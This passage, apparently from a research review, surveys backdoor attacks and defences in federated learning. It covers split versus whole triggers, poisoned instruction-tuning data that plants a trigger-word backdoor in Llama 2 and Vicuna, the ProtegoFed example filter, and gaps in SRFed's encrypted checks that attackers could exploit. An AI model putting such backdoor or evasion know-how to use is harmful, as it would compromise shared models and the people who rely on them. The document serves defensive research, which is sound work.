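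Dao and colleagues also found programming errors in published attack code. The version of DeepSight in the 3DFed code calculated distances incorrectly, which made it much worse at detecting malicious updates. Errors like this could help explain why DeepSight did so well in its designers' tests and so badly in those of Wan and colleagues, though there is no evidence that Wan and colleagues used the faulty code.

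### Split triggers or more attackers?

Researchers often test defences with a split trigger, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of the pattern. This attack is reputed to be stronger and harder to detect than an attack by a single client with the whole trigger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, point out that the usual comparison changes both the number of attackers and whether the trigger is split. None of the 19 studies of coordinated backdoors they examined compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers each using the whole one.

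One study used 875 training runs to separate the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger among them. In most runs, up to four of 100 clients were attackers, and the server picked ten clients per round. Going from one attacker to four or more, each using the whole trigger, raised attack success every time, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed attack success by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the training settings were equally well chosen for both versions. In a version with scaled updates, the success rate of one attacker who attacked four times was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers who each attacked once.

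Whether splitting the trigger helped the attack depended on where the pieces were. The original attack puts four short bars close together in one corner of the image. On CIFAR-10, 100 rounds after the attack ended, this split trigger was 9.6 points less successful than the whole one, but a version with one bar in each corner was 16.6 points more successful. Lian and colleagues added the tests with separated bars after seeing their main results and ran each configuration only five times, though the advantage appeared in all five runs.

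Splitting the trigger did not help malicious updates pass the server's checks. With the bars close together, attack success on CIFAR-10 against FLAME was 28% for the whole trigger and 9% for the split one. Against FLTrust, it was 21% and 7%. Lian and colleagues then tried to repair the trained models with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. With the bars in the four corners, the split backdoor survived this repair better, still working 58% of the time compared with 35% for the whole one.

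A model trained on separate pieces of a trigger also learns to respond to each piece alone. The best single piece was typically 86% as effective as the full pattern, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. A defence could therefore suppress the full pattern and leave a working piece behind. This did not happen in the repair tests, but Lian and colleagues found no test for it in the 15 defence and attack papers they checked. A low attack success rate with the usual split trigger is weaker evidence for a defence than it seems, because tests usually cover only the compact layout and the complete pattern.

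### Poisoned examples spread over honest clients

In all these tests, some clients are malicious and the rest have clean data. That is a doubtful assumption for language models. Organisations that jointly train a model to follow instructions often collect examples from users or public datasets, where anyone can slip in poisoned examples, so honest clients then train on bad data.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten clients and two seven-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The clients trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save memory and communication. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a few meaningless letter combinations in a question. The backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time when 10% of the examples were poisoned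 and spread over all the clients, and more than 70% of the time when 2% were.

Averaging helps the backdoor to accumulate. If each of 100 updates contains the same backdoor component of length 0.1 and an unrelated part of length 1 in a random direction, the average keeps the backdoor component at 0.1, while the random parts shrink to about 1/√100 = 0.1. The backdoor component is a tenth as long as the random part in each update, but about the same length in the average.

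Zhao and colleagues then varied the number of clients that had poisoned examples. Krum and FreqFed kept attack success close to zero while fewer than half the clients were affected, but failed once most were. The paper's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective against this threat is too strong, since two of the three it tested worked when only a minority of clients were affected. But when every client is affected, Krum can only choose among affected updates, and excluding whole clients cannot leave a clean group.

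*ProtegoFed* filters individual examples instead. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, argue that excluding a client also wastes its clean data, which is usually most of what it has. Their filter runs once, before training:

1. Each client calculates the gradient that every one of its examples would produce in part of the model's last layer. It converts the gradients into frequencies and clusters the examples.
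2. It sends the server the centre of its largest cluster.
3. The server clusters these centres, averages the largest group and sends the result back to all clients.
4. Each client adds this average to its own data as a reference point, clusters everything again and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as the reference.

The exchange with the server is necessary because a single client has too few examples to separate poisoned ones from clean ones reliably. When ten clients each ran an earlier filter of this kind independently, using Llama 2, it found only about half of the poisoned examples.

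In the main tests, 25 clients had similar data and 10% of each client's examples were poisoned. Across four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, the new filter found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero every time. Krum left attack success above 90% in 12 of the 16 cases. Accuracy stayed close to its level without a defence. In the hardest case, about a quarter of the discarded examples were clean, judging from the reported figures.

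All the attacks made the model add the same sentence with a malicious link, so the poisoned examples had an unusually uniform effect on the gradients. Poisoned examples with varied outputs might be harder to separate from clean ones. The method also needs every client to follow the procedure honestly. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining it with a defence against malicious clients, but this would again need most clients to be honest.

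### Inspecting updates that the server cannot see

As Lian and colleagues note, secure aggregation removes the information that most server-side filters need, so Krum, FLAME, DeepSight and MESAS cannot run under it.

One approach, used in RoFL (2021) and EIFFeL (2022), is to make each client prove cryptographically that its update satisfies a rule, such as a maximum length, without revealing the update. The proof takes extra computation, which grows with the size of the model, and it cannot stop a backdoored update that satisfies the rule. Proving that one update is short is also easier than comparing it with the other clients' updates, as clustering requires.

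CustodianFL's proofs concern the server's honesty instead, and the server still sees the updates.

Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, lets the server calculate a few chosen numbers from encrypted models. It uses functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one particular calculation and nothing else. The clients create these keys together, so they need no trusted third party. For each layer of client k's model, the server learns only

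⟨Lₖ, G⟩ / ‖G‖

which is how far the client's layer extends in the direction of the global model's layer. The server clusters clients by these numbers, discards the cluster whose members agree least with their own centre, and decrypts only the combined model of the rest.

SRFed classified 70% of 0s correctly in a test with 20 clients, half of them labelling 0s as 4s, and very uneven data. The six other methods classified almost no 0s correctly. SRFed took 58% less time in total than ShieldFL, an earlier encrypted defence, and 22% less than an encrypted method with no defence.

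These savings are relative to other encrypted systems, so they do not measure the overhead that encryption adds to ordinary training. SRFed encrypts each parameter separately. With keys based on a 2,048-bit number, a common size, each parameter would take 512 bytes instead of four. One update of the digit network would then grow from 6.7 to about 850 megabytes, which might be practical for hospitals but probably not for phones.

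Reducing each layer to one number also leaves much unchecked. If a layer of the global model is (3, 4), the very different client layers (4, 4) and (0, 7) both give 5.6. An attacker could make any change at right angles to the global model without affecting this number. Lu tested only flipped labels and random noise, and the proof of robustness assumes that malicious models differ clearly from honest ones and agree less among themselves than honest ones do. Attackers who all sent the same update would agree perfectly, so the server might keep them and discard the honest clients. The design also assumes that the server follows the protocol, even if it is curious about the data.

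### Honest clients with rare data

Overall accuracy can hide the harm done to clients with rare data. To illustrate this, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class except one, trained a model with the trimmed mean, and attacked it. The table compares overall accuracy with the average accuracy across the ten classes.

| Data | Overall, no attack | Overall, attacked | Class average, no attack | Class average, attacked |
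|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71% | 43% | 71% | 43% |
| One dominant class | 68% | 48% | 52% | 27% |

Under attack, the accuracy of the model with one dominant class fell from about 48% to 23% on the nine smaller classes, while its accuracy on the dominant class was still 64%. The dominant class keeps overall accuracy higher, so by that measure the model seems to withstand the attack better.

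Similar damage can occur with no attacker. When Dao and colleagues ran detectors in rounds without malicious clients, FLAME excluded 39% of the updates and DeepSight 26%, yet accuracy was 73% and 74% respectively, close to the 75% of plain averaging. As with FedSurrogate, these averages do not show whether the same clients are excluded each time. Some robust rules reduce accuracy far more. In the same benchmark, training from scratch with the median reached only 54%, and FoolsGold reached 10%.

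A server can at least record how often it excludes each client and ask clients to measure the model's accuracy on their own data. Malicious clients could lie, but a hospital that the server excludes in most rounds and that also reports poor accuracy is worth investigating. Filtering examples instead of clients loses less data, although a small group of unusual but correct examples could also end up in the wrong cluster. Ditto (2021) has each client train a personal model that stays close to the global one. This helps an excluded hospital serve its own patients, but other hospitals with only one or two similar patients gain nothing from its data.

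Updates alone cannot always distinguish attackers from honest clients with rare data, so the server needs other evidence. In a group of a few dozen hospitals, the operator can ask a flagged member about its patients before excluding it, but this is not possible with a phone that may never connect again.
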